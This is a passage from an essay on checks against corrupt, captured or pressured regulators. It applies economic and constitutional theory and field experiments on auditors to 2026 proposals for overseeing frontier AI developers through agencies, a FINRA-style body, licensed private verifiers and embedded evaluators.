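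Mehta claims only that these measures would reduce the risk. An expiry date is useless against a president whose party controls the legislature, and it could also end a good regulator during a quiet period. Courts may hesitate to question anything officials describe as national security. A government willing to ignore judges could also ignore the statute, although it could seize a developer's computers even if there were no statute.

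How much a later government gains depends on which powers it inherits. The Illinois law would give a vindictive official fairly little power, because the attorney general has to sue to collect its modest fines, and a large developer could afford to fight and wait for the ruling. The daily fines in the AI Kill Switch Act would make waiting far more expensive. The fear of political misuse is therefore a weak reason to oppose audits and incident reports, but a strong reason to refuse any official a shutdown power that doesn't require a prompt hearing before a judge.

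## Checks that do not depend on good officials

A prompt hearing protects a developer from a vindictive official only if the judge has some reason to stand up to that official. Every other protection against error, capture and misuse has the same weakness, because fallible people operate it. The classic reply is that these protections can work as long as each person gains by resisting the others, even if none of them is especially good.

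### Supposing every official a knave

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), David Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a government should suppose every man "a knave" who pursues only his private interest. He admitted that it seems strange for a maxim to be true in politics but false in fact.

Hume thought the maxim was sensible because people behave worse in groups. Honor restrains a person who acts alone, but a member of a party can count on his own side to approve whatever helps it. An assembly decides by majority, so if private interest sways 51 of 100 members, the assembly acts as if none of them cared about the public. A regulator with mostly decent staff could go wrong in the same way. Hume therefore judged a constitution by whether each body would serve the public by pursuing its separate interest.

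In February 1788, James Madison applied similar reasoning to the proposed US Constitution in *The Federalist 51*. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. Each branch of government needs the legal power to resist the others, and its members need personal motives to use that power. Madison wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing members of the others. He also didn't want them to depend on the other branches for their pay, because a judge whose salary the legislature could cut at will would be independent only in name.

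According to this reply, regulators are as self-interested as developers, but rules can make it in their interest to be honest. Rivalry can help with honest errors too, because someone who gains by exposing a colleague will look for mistakes as well as bribes. But it can't help much if the rival wouldn't recognize the mistake.

### The price of silence

The economist Jean Tirole made the idea more precise in "Hierarchies and Bureaucracies" (1986). His model has a principal, a supervisor and an agent, who could be a legislature, a regulator and a company. The legislature relies on the regulator for information about the company that it can't get itself. The regulator sometimes finds hard evidence, which it can hide but not forge. The company would lose money if the legislature saw this evidence, so it may offer the regulator a share of that money to hide it.

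Suppose an examiner finds a flaw in a model that would cost the developer $10 million if she reported it. The developer would pay up to $10 million for her silence. But a secret payment is usually worth less to the recipient than it costs the payer, because it may have to take the form of a holiday or a later job, and both sides risk exposure. If each dollar the developer spends is worth 40 cents to the examiner, the developer's best offer is worth $4 million to her. She will report the flaw if she gains more than $4 million from reporting it.

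The gain can take forms other than cash, such as a promotion, a better reputation or not going to prison. A legislature can also make silence harder to buy. If a ban on later employment reduced the value of each secret dollar to 10 cents, the examiner would need to gain only $1 million from reporting. Or the legislature could reduce the penalty for developers that fix their flaws quickly. If a report cost the developer $2 million instead of $10 million, the most it could offer the examiner would be worth $800,000 to her. But the lower penalty would also give the developer less reason to avoid flaws in the first place.

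Large rewards for bad news can also encourage exaggeration and extortion. The supervisor in Tirole's model can't forge evidence, but a real examiner may be able to exaggerate it, or threaten to do so unless the developer pays her. Rewards are therefore safest when someone else can repeat the test.

The developer might also pay the examiner before she finds anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes money in advance not to look. Suppose neither side knows whether the model has the $10 million flaw, the examiner has a 5% chance of finding one, and a proper examination takes effort she values at $20,000. The developer stands to lose $500,000 on average, so it can make an offer worth $200,000 to her. A $4 million reward for finding a flaw is also worth $200,000 on average, but she has to do the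 work to get it, so she is better off taking the developer's money. The reward would have to be $4.4 million to make looking worthwhile. If the chance of finding a flaw were 50%, $4.04 million would be enough. Payments not to look are therefore a bigger danger when examinations are hard and seldom find anything.

A supervisor can also conspire with the people who employ her. Vafaï's *La collusion dans les firmes* adds this possibility to the standard model, in which only the supervisor and the agent can collude. For example, a regulator and a president could agree to hide test results that clear a developer. Some of the people who see the results should therefore answer to neither of them.

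A check can be useful even when it doesn't stop bribery. Polinsky and Shavell observe in *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement* that bribes weaken a rule because they cost less than the official penalty. Suppose the fine for skipping a safety test is $1 million, but an official will ignore the violation for $500,000. A company that saves $600,000 by skipping the test will pay the bribe. If investigators make bribery riskier, so that the company also faces an average penalty of $200,000 for paying, skipping the test costs $700,000 and the company runs it, even though the official is as corrupt as before.

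### A job worth keeping

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, approached the problem through officials' pay. An official who would lose a valuable job if caught taking a bribe has a reason to refuse it. Ben Olken's *Corruption Lecture* (2017) derives how valuable the job has to be.

Let w be the value of keeping the job, v the value of the official's best alternative, b the bribe and q the probability that someone detects it. If she refuses, she has w. If she accepts and someone catches her, she loses both the job and the bribe, which leaves her with v. If nobody does, she has w + b. Accepting is therefore worth qv + (1 − q)(w + b) on average, and she does at least as well by refusing if

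w ≥ qv + (1 − q)(w + b).

Subtracting (1 − q)w from both sides and then dividing by q gives

w − v ≥ b(1 − q)/q.

To deter an official from taking a $50,000 bribe when the chance of detection is 10%, the job must be worth at least $450,000 more to her than the alternative. The necessary premium falls to $50,000 at a 50% chance of detection and to about $5,600 at 90%. These amounts are totals over the rest of her expected career, not annual salary.

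Frontier developers could afford to offer far more than $50,000. If a developer offered $5 million and the job was worth $500,000 more than the alternative, the chance of detection would have to be about 91% to deter the official. High pay alone is unlikely to protect an AI regulator. Prison or a fine would help, because a penalty worth F to an official who is caught reduces the premium she needs by F.

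Becker and Stigler suggested that new officials could buy their jobs for about the value of the wage premium, so that they wouldn't be overpaid overall. In theory, a government could then make the premium enormous and spend almost nothing on detection. But the scheme would protect against dishonest officials only if the government itself were honest, because, as Olken points out, a government that collected large entry fees would be tempted to fire officials without cause and sell their jobs again.

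Companies face a similar choice between checking employees often and punishing theft severely. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, asked why companies spend so much on checking when, under simple theories, they should check rarely and impose huge penalties. The most plausible explanations they found were legal limits on the penalties in employment contracts and the damage harsh punishment does to morale.

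Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found some evidence that pay and detection work together. They studied what public hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for identical supplies before and after a crackdown on corruption in September 1996. Prices fell by about 15% in the first nine months, when officials expected the most scrutiny, but were only about 10% below their original level over the next seven. Over the whole period, without adjusting for the intensity of the audits, the researchers found no sign that better-paid purchasing officers got lower prices. They did find evidence of this in the later phase, when the audits had eased but not stopped.

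This is roughly what the formula predicts. Pay matters most when the chance of detection is moderate, because even a badly paid official has reason to be honest when detection is nearly certain, and no realistic salary is enough when it is very unlikely. But Olken thinks the study probably does not settle the question. One possible weakness is that hospitals that paid their purchasing officers more may also have differed in other ways.

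Pay also affects who applies. In an experiment in Mexico, Ernesto Dal Bó and two colleagues randomly offered either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month for jobs in a rural public works program. Applicants who saw the higher offer scored slightly better on a test of motivation for public service, although fewer of them had done charity work in the past year. But a government can't count on attracting honest people. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked university students in India to roll a die 42 times in private and paid them according to the total they reported. Students who reported suspiciously high totals were about 6 percentage points more likely to want a government job, though the estimate is imprecise.

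### Giving outsiders the regulator's file

A government can also discourage silence by letting more people see the evidence. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposed giving public-interest groups, such as environmental organizations, access to all the information a regulator has, a seat at its negotiations with a company, and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute.

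All three rights matter. Without access to the regulator's file, a group that could sue might never learn that an examiner had ignored a dangerous result. If it could see the file but had no right to act, it could only complain, and a captured regulator could ignore the complaint.

Suppose three independent people can now see the $10 million flaw, and each would gain $1.5 million by reporting it. If each dollar the developer spends on silencing someone is worth only 40 cents to that person, it has to spend $3.75 million to silence one of them and $11.25 million to silence all three, which is more than it would save. With only one examiner, the legislature needed a reward of more than $4 million to get the same result. If only the first person to report gets the reward, the legislature never pays more than $1.5 million.

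This proposal also helps with Olson's problem that no individual has enough at stake to oppose a company's lobbyists. An organized group can hire experts and read test reports that ordinary people would not read.

The group is fallible too. It may prefer frightening cases because they attract donations, or go easy on a company that funds it. It may also push a regulator to block safe models, since it suffers little when that happens. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making the position contestable, so that a rival group could replace one that had become lazy or friendly with the industry. This doesn't solve the problem of secrecy, because a file that explains how to make a model help with a pathogen is dangerous in anyone's hands, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

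### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could cause heavy pollution to submit an outside audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports.

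*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the system had largely broken down. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, too little to cover the measurements an auditor was supposed to take. For suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of the factories were within the legal limit and that 73% were just below it. When independent teams measured the same chimneys, 59% of the factories were over the limit.

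The researchers worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly chose about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat for the new rules. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings, with 52,500 rupees per audit for the most accurate half and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

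Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the limit. The new rules cut the rate of false reports by about 80%. The factories' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary between factories. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and still found that auditors reported higher pollution at factories under the new rules. The same firms behaved differently under different incentives, which is direct evidence against the premise that moving a decision between equally fallible people can't make it safer.

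The experiment is a limited guide for other regulators because the researchers introduced the changes as a package and can't say how much each part contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy pay helped. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor with higher pay but no repeat visits could still accept bribes, and an auditor who faced repeat visits but depended on factories for work would still gain from a reputation for leniency.

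False reporting also continued, though at a lower rate. Under the new rules, auditors put 39% of the particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat visits. The reform relied on a regulator that punished polluters. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the factories had their water or electricity cut off at least once for violations. Accurate reports would probably have made little difference to air quality if the regulator had ignored them.

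### Road money in Indonesia

In an experiment published in 2007, Olken tested a check within government. Indonesian villages were building roads with public money, and each project had about a 4% chance of an inspection by the central government's audit agency. Olken randomly selected some villages and told the people in charge, before construction began, that an audit was certain.

To measure theft, he compared what each village said it spent with an independent estimate of what the road cost. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to see how much material they contained, and survey teams asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Some material is always lost, even in honest construction, so the researchers also built four short roads themselves to measure how much.

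About 28% of reported spending was missing in villages without the guaranteed audit, compared with about 19% in villages with it. If audits did nothing, a difference this large would occur about 6% of the time. The evidence was somewhat stronger when Olken included other small projects built alongside the roads. The audited villages also used more materials instead of just reporting lower prices, so their residents got better roads.

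Making an audit certain reduced the missing money by less than a third, probably because the auditors rarely found proof of theft. They reported problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as a missing receipt or an oral bid that should have been in writing. Corruption among the auditors seems a less likely explanation, because their scores tended to agree with those of Olken's engineers. The auditors presented their findings at a village meeting, and there was only a small chance of prosecution. In Becker and Stigler's formula, then, q is the chance that a corrupt official suffers for it, which can be low even if an inspection is certain.

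Some of the corruption also moved to hiring. Auditors examined the accounts and the road but not the list of workers, and the people in charge gave more of the paid work to relatives. Being related to the head of a project raised a villager's chance of getting work on it by about 14 percentage points more in audited villages than elsewhere. Similarly, if a regulator checks only a developer's final tests, corner-cutting could move to an earlier stage that nobody examines.

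### Who guards the guards?

Both experiments needed people to check the checkers, and nobody tested whether those people would stay honest for decades. A critic can reply that they would need checking too, as would whoever checked them, and so on without end.

Leonid Hurwicz took up this problem in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, his 2007 Nobel Prize lecture in economics. The question comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who was mocking the idea of hiring guards to keep wives faithful. In Plato's *Republic*, by contrast, a character finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. If Juvenal is right, the guards need guards of their own, who need guards in turn, and so on. No society has an infinite supply of guards, so enforcement seems impossible.

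Hurwicz thought that ordinary experience counts against this conclusion, because people follow many rules fairly well. He described enforcement as a feature of a larger game in which everyone can make illegal moves as well as legal ones. Enforcement succeeds when illegal moves leave people worse off than legal ones.

A few rules need no human guard. Hurwicz's example is a parking lot with spikes that puncture the tires of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. He also thought that some people, whom he called intervenors, sincerely support the rules and have enough power or respect to discourage corruption among others. They may be rare, but a well-run society tries to make them judges and leaders.

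He argued that elections help even without any intervenors. Suppose a law protects citizens from other people's dangerous behavior, and elected politicians supervise the officials who enforce it. If the politicians let those officials take bribes, citizens can vote the politicians out. Voters do this for their own safety, so nobody has to supervise the voters.

Overseers can check one another in a circle, which avoids the need for an endless chain of them. A regulator can check developers, a court can check the regulator, a legislature can investigate the court and change the law, and voters who would suffer from a dangerous model can replace the legislators. None of them has to be trustworthy without supervision, as long as each gains more by exposing the next one's misconduct than by staying silent.

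A circle can also keep everyone corrupt. Hurwicz noted that even a normally law-abiding person may not gain by following the rules when everyone else breaks them. In a simple model from Olken's lecture, a corrupt official's chance of being caught equals the share of officials who are honest, because corrupt ones don't report each other. If the bribe and the job's premium are both $50,000, an official gains by taking bribes only when more than half of the others do. An agency that starts with 60% corrupt officials will therefore tend to become entirely corrupt, while one that starts with 40% will tend to become honest.

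This has an encouraging side, since a temporary crackdown could move an agency from 60% to 40% and have permanent effects. Expectations also matter. *Fundamental theory of institutions* (Myerson, 2009) reviews Hurwicz's account and suggests an alternative that allows for focal points, which are outcomes people settle on because each expects the others to. If officials expect their colleagues to report bribes, reporting becomes the sensible choice.

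The critic's argument therefore shows that no single guard can be trusted alone, but not that guards can't keep one another honest. It does suggest that the classic reply is a little too optimistic. Somebody has to reform a corrupt agency, and while most of its officials are corrupt, trying is against each one's own interest. Ordinary motives may be enough to keep a system of checks working, but getting it started could take a few of Hurwicz's intervenors.

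The legislators who design the checks are also fallible. A party in power may not want a strong court to review its regulator, but if it expects to lose office within a few years, it has a selfish reason to limit the powers its opponents will inherit.

### How the circle breaks

Checks tend to fail when the people meant to watch each other depend on the same source of money. A president who controlled the budgets of both a regulator and its inspector general, the official who investigates its misconduct, could quiet both by threatening cuts. The Gujarat reform removed a similar dependence by paying auditors from a central fund instead of having the factories pay them.

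Hume noticed that the British House of Commons alone could grant money to the Crown, so in theory it could have taken over every other power of government by making its grants conditional. He thought it didn't because the Crown had many well-paid offices to give away, and enough members wanted one. So this patronage, which Hume's contemporaries called corruption, checked the Commons when the king's formal veto could not. But the Crown could use the same offices to silence members who were supposed to restrain it, so Hume thought the question was how much of this influence a constitution should allow.

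A similar failure occurs when one person chooses the regulator, the auditor and the judge, because all three have reason to protect that person and perhaps each other. Madison accepted an exception for judges, who need unusual qualifications that voters may not be able to assess. He thought permanent tenure would soon end any sense of dependence on whoever had appointed them. A regulator's technical experts could also have tenure, although this makes it harder to remove one who is lazy or wrong.

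A circle can also fail because everyone in it relies on the same information. Suppose three checkers each have a 40% chance of detecting a $50,000 bribe. If they work from separate evidence and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one detects it is about 78%, and the job needs to be worth only about $13,800 more than the alternative to deter the bribe. If they all read the same company report, and either all catch the bribe or all miss it, the chance stays at 40%, the same as with one checker, and the job needs to be worth $75,000 more.

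Finally, checkers can collude. Officials who deal with each other every year can trade favors, and each may know something embarrassing about the other. Suppose an inspector could earn a $100,000 reward by exposing a colleague, but would then lose help from other colleagues worth $30,000 a year for five years. Ignoring interest, she is $50,000 better off staying silent. An outsider who needs no favors would collect the reward. This is a good reason to let members of rival parties, journalists or public-interest groups see the evidence.

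Madison also hoped that dividing power between federal and state governments would help, since each would check the other while the branches within each did the same. This works only if each level can expose the other's failures. When state and federal examiners took turns inspecting banks, the more lenient agency could partly undo the stricter one's work.

### What checks cost

Madison conceded that separate appointments would bring "some additional expence", and good checks often cost much more than bad ones. In Gujarat, the fixed audit fee was nearly twice what factories had been paying, and the repeat visits cost extra. The higher price can still be worth paying, because the cheaper audits had produced mostly false information.

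Delay is harder to avoid. If four offices review a decision one after another and each takes three weeks, a developer waits 12 weeks for an answer. The offices could review it at the same time and finish in three weeks, but then none could examine how the others reached their conclusions.

When several offices must agree before a regulator can act, the regulator may fail to act at all. Suppose a government can shut down a dangerous AI system only if three offices approve, and each would approve a justified shutdown 90% of the time and an unjustified one 20% of the time. If they judge independently, only 0.8% of unjustified shutdowns go ahead, but 27% of justified ones are blocked. The government can avoid most of this danger by letting one office order a brief shutdown that ends unless the others confirm it, though some of these brief shutdowns will be mistaken.

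A power can go unused even when one person holds it. Madison worried that a president with an absolute veto over legislation might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. An official with a veto over AI models could likewise approve every model routinely, then block a rival's product when a president asks her to.

Checks can also make people less honest. In a model by Sliwka (2007), some people behave fairly only if they believe most others do. An employer who imposes tight controls reveals that she expects selfishness, and these people may then become selfish too. A government that follows Hume's maxim runs this risk, because it treats everyone as a knave although most people aren't. In Gujarat, any such effect was too small to cancel the benefits of the new rules, but many auditors there had already been filing false reports. An agency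 with mostly honest staff has more to lose by treating them all as suspects.

Sharing a decision among many officials also makes it harder to blame any of them. This encourages carelessness, as when several people approve a document that none of them has read, and it can make corruption less risky for the officials involved. Suppose an inquiry into a suspicious approval would catch a corrupt official half the time if she had decided alone, but only one time in 10 if five people had signed it and each could blame the others. The premium needed to make her refuse a $50,000 bribe would then rise from $50,000 to $450,000 by Becker and Stigler's formula. A regulator can avoid much of this by giving each official a separate question and recording who answered it, so that one person signs for the hacking tests and another for the evidence about weapons.

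## Who would check the auditors and regulators of AI

By late 2026, politicians, companies and researchers had proposed several ways to check frontier developers. Each proposed checker could also be mistaken, captured or pressured. Five questions help compare the proposals: who appoints the checker, who pays it, what it can see, what it can stop, and who reviews its decisions. A checker has reason to please whoever appoints and pays it. One that sees little will make more errors, one that can stop nothing can only object, and one whose decisions nobody reviews can keep making the same mistake.

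### An agency that can block a model

Amodei would give the most power to a government agency. According to Hot Air's summary of his November essay, government agencies or private organizations they license would run mandatory tests for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company. An agency would also set thresholds for what models can do, each with matching safety requirements. It could block a model that crossed a threshold without meeting the requirements, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

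Amodei suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing office in the Commerce Department, for this last job. The department suspended Anthropic's models in June. Congress would presumably pay for CAISI, so developers couldn't threaten its budget directly, but a president could still pressure its staff.

Amodei had asked for a similar power in June, when he compared frontier models to airplanes. Turan (2026) reports in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* that he wanted regulation modeled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration. The comparison is less reassuring than he may have intended, since that agency let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking of the 737 MAX. Anthropic's June framework was mild in places. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would give developers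 15 days to report a serious security incident, while Illinois allows 72 hours for a critical safety incident.

Hot Air describes the power to block as "subject to a defined administrative process." Much of the protection against political misuse depends on the details of that process. American agencies normally have to give reasons for such decisions, and courts can overturn those the evidence doesn't support. A good process would also let the developer see the agency's test results, respond to them, and get a quick appeal.

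Even a good process may protect developers better than it protects the public. A developer has a strong reason to appeal when the agency blocks its model, and it can afford the lawyers. If the agency approves a dangerous model, the people it will harm don't know that yet, so nobody appeals. An official who dislikes losing in court will therefore lean towards approval. Congress could reduce this bias by letting licensed outside evaluators challenge approvals.

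Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, supports much of Amodei's plan but doubts that it would restrain a company that wanted to evade it. He asks who would audit the risk assessments that developers have to write, and who would decide whether they were good enough. He doesn't know how to specify these assessments so that Meta, xAI or Anthropic itself couldn't game them. By his account, Anthropic has already written one safety document to satisfy California's law, alongside the one it takes seriously. The major developers already test their models, so a legal duty to test would change little unless a bad result had consequences.

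The agency could impose those consequences if it had the power to block and was willing to use it. It would also need to run some of its own tests, because a developer can tailor a report to its readers more easily than it can prepare for a test it hasn't seen.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so judging models case by case will fail and companies will continue to act dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026). Some people who study AI testing share part of this concern. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are getting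 less accurate as AI systems become more complex.

One part of Amodei's plan depends less on such tests. The 60- to 90-day wait before a new model can help build its successor would apply whether or not an examiner had found anything wrong with it. But officials would still have some discretion. Anthropic's own 14-day wait exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and a law would probably do the same. They would then have to decide whether a research project makes future models safer or just more capable, and many projects do both.

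Other critics think the waits are too short. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have instead proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A ban would leave less room for bargaining over each model, but officials would still have to judge which models it covered.

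Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will support them. He says the company's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an October draft that would have let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei rejects that limit in his essay. Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes, so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports it.

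The agency would also need enough skilled people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposed federal framework, concludes that a requirement to pass an assessment before release would be only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows.

Federal officials already review some models, but outsiders can't tell how well. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes a voluntary testing framework that the White House finalized by early August and still hadn't published in September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. An agency with legal power to block models would be much harder to trust if it were this secretive.

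### A FINRA for AI

In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory organization for AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes FINRA as an industry-funded body that oversees American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Mark Thomas had proposed the idea in Lawfare in April, and Google had adopted the structure in June. Days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House was reviewing.

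Hassabis wants the standards body's board to include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Demis Hassabis calls for testing of AI models by standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying its funding would "likely mostly come from industry," so that it could attract world-class experts and pay for large-scale testing. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*.

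Industry money would help an oversight body hire staff, since governments struggle to match developers' salaries, but the companies would then be funding the body that oversees them. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has a milder form of this problem because it has more than 3,000 member firms, while there are only about five frontier developers. If five developers split a $200 million budget equally and one left, the body would lose $40 million, a fifth of its income. If FINRA's members all paid the same, losing one would reduce its income by about 0.03%. Brokers also can't easily leave, because American law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong.

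Congress could remove much of this dependence by making membership compulsory and setting the payment as a share of revenue. Developers would then owe the money whether or not they liked the body's decisions. Congress would also have to decide who chooses the board, since even outside experts would depend on the companies to some extent if the companies could replace them.

Government supervision of FINRA matters because the SEC approves its rules, and brokers can appeal its penalties to the SEC and then to a federal court. But a second regulator doesn't help if it misses the same problems as the first. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, owned a brokerage that FINRA and its predecessor had examined, and the SEC had received several warnings about him. Neither uncovered the fraud before he confessed in December 2008. FINRA said afterwards that it had authority over his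 brokerage but not over the investment-advice business where he committed the fraud.

Defenders of self-regulation can fairly point out that the government agency had the authority FINRA lacked and also failed. That gap in authority still matters for AI, because a body that tested models only in the month before release would have no authority over a developer's internal tests.

AI also has no equivalent of the SEC. CAISI could take the role, but it would need enough expertise to overrule a body whose staff might be better paid. Supervision is most needed for the power to coordinate a slowdown. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, and a board influenced by the leading companies could time a slowdown to hold back a rival that was catching up.

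### Private regulators with a government license

In "Regulatory Markets" (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. Governments would set the goals, and the regulators would compete to find good ways to achieve them. Hadfield and Clark hoped this would make up for legislators' lack of technical knowledge without leaving companies to regulate themselves.

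Competition between regulators could also reward leniency. In the earlier example, a regulator passed 30% of dangerous models. Suppose three licensed regulators each do the same, their errors are independent, and a developer can go to the next one after a refusal. Each additional regulator then gives the developer another try, and the chance that at least one of the three passes a given dangerous model is about 66%.

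A government could prevent this by choosing the regulator itself, or by making one regulator's refusal binding on the others. It could also revoke the license of any regulator whose approvals led to harm. That threat should work fairly well against frequent, visible harms, but a lenient regulator might collect fees for years before one of its approvals led to a catastrophe.

The Institute for Security and Technology makes a more practical argument against building a market of private assessors. It argues that, because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could assess them faster and more independently than an industry built from scratch.

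California nearly tried a version of this idea, but its legislature removed most of the powers from the bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes earlier drafts that would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and withdraw certification from those that no longer met the requirements. In one draft, certification was a defense against lawsuits over injuries the model caused. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove.

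Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the rules for designating "independent verification organizations." No developer has to hire one. The law gives verifiers no power to stop a release or to see anything a client doesn't want to show. A court can consider an audit in a lawsuit but doesn't have to treat it as decisive. A careless developer therefore can't count on an easily obtained certificate to protect it in court, but it also has less reason to seek an audit.

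The developer would choose and pay its own verifier. The law allows payment at market rates and forbids fees that depend on the result, but strict rules on paper didn't keep Gujarat's auditors honest. The state can suspend a verifier, and its procedures must consider conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and lapses in cybersecurity. Each year, verifiers must also tell the agency and the legislature about any funding changes that affect their independence.

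Newsom signed a second law, AB 1405, that regulates AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells audits of compliance with California's AI laws must be on a state registry. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't judge their own earlier work, and each report must describe any important gaps in their evidence or access. An audit firm can't punish employees for reporting it to the state with good reason. Before removing an auditor from the registry, the state must give written reasons and a chance to contest them or fix the problem.

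The legislature weakened this bill too. Earlier drafts barred an auditor from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only forbids people to seek or accept such a job while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could write a lenient report and apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends. The auditor gives its report to the company, and the law doesn't require either of them to send it to the state.

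At a committee hearing described by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature, saying there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors. She said a registry without them would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust. Her objection has some support in the final law, which requires auditors to follow recognized standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available." But the registry may not open until 2029, and people are more likely to agree on standards once somebody has to use them.

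### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could see much more than an auditor who visits once a year. Amodei promised in September to admit them to Anthropic, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. His November proposal would require every frontier developer to admit evaluators, who could work for the government or for private organizations it licenses. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, he wants them to check whether a company's safety practices are adequate and work as described. An evaluator who can watch the tests and question the staff is harder to fool with a polished report, and Mowshowitz accepts that embedded evaluators might partly answer his worry about gaming.

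Mowshowitz called the voluntary commitments excellent but thinks they haven't fully worked in practice. He says companies are letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access an employee has, partly to protect intellectual property. That concern is reasonable, because an evaluator who works at several competing companies could carry a valuable idea from one to another, even by accident. A law could punish leaks and still guarantee access, so that a company couldn't use secrecy as an excuse to hide a bad test result.

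An embedded evaluator can't stop a release, so the value of what she learns depends on whom she can tell. If her contract lets her report only to the company's managers, they can ignore her findings and decline to renew the contract. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that companies and evaluators hadn't settled the reporting structure, the level of access or the funding.

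CNBC also describes a dispute that shows how access can fail. OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it is committed to embedding outside assessors.

The public evidence doesn't establish who is right. But Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An evaluator will learn little from frightened staff, however good her access to the computers is. AB 1405 protects an audit firm's employees who report the firm's misconduct, but not a developer's employees who talk to the auditor. A statute could extend that protection to them and require evaluators to report serious findings directly to a government agency.

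### What evaluators depend on

AI evaluators' published funding and access arrangements raise questions about their independence, even setting aside some critics' accusations that they have personal ties to AI companies. CNBC describes a handful of small evaluation groups, mostly nonprofits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. As of 2025, METR said it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it used free model access and computing credits they provided.

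A group with this arrangement could lose its access, though not a fee, if it publishes a harsh report. If an evaluator works with three developers and one cuts it off, the evaluator loses a third of its work, while the developer only has to find a replacement. This helps explain the "soft pressure" that METR's Rif Saurous described to the California Senate. NPR also reports that evaluators face a lopsided power dynamic with the companies they assess.

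Donors can create pressure too, because those who give out of fear of an AI catastrophe may prefer to fund a group that finds alarming results. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the groups need a viable business model and asked who would pay for their work. A government could collect a fee from every developer and pay evaluators from a common fund, as the researchers did with auditors in Gujarat. It could also give licensed evaluators a legal right of access, so that a developer couldn't retaliate by cutting them off.

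### Outside testers make mistakes too

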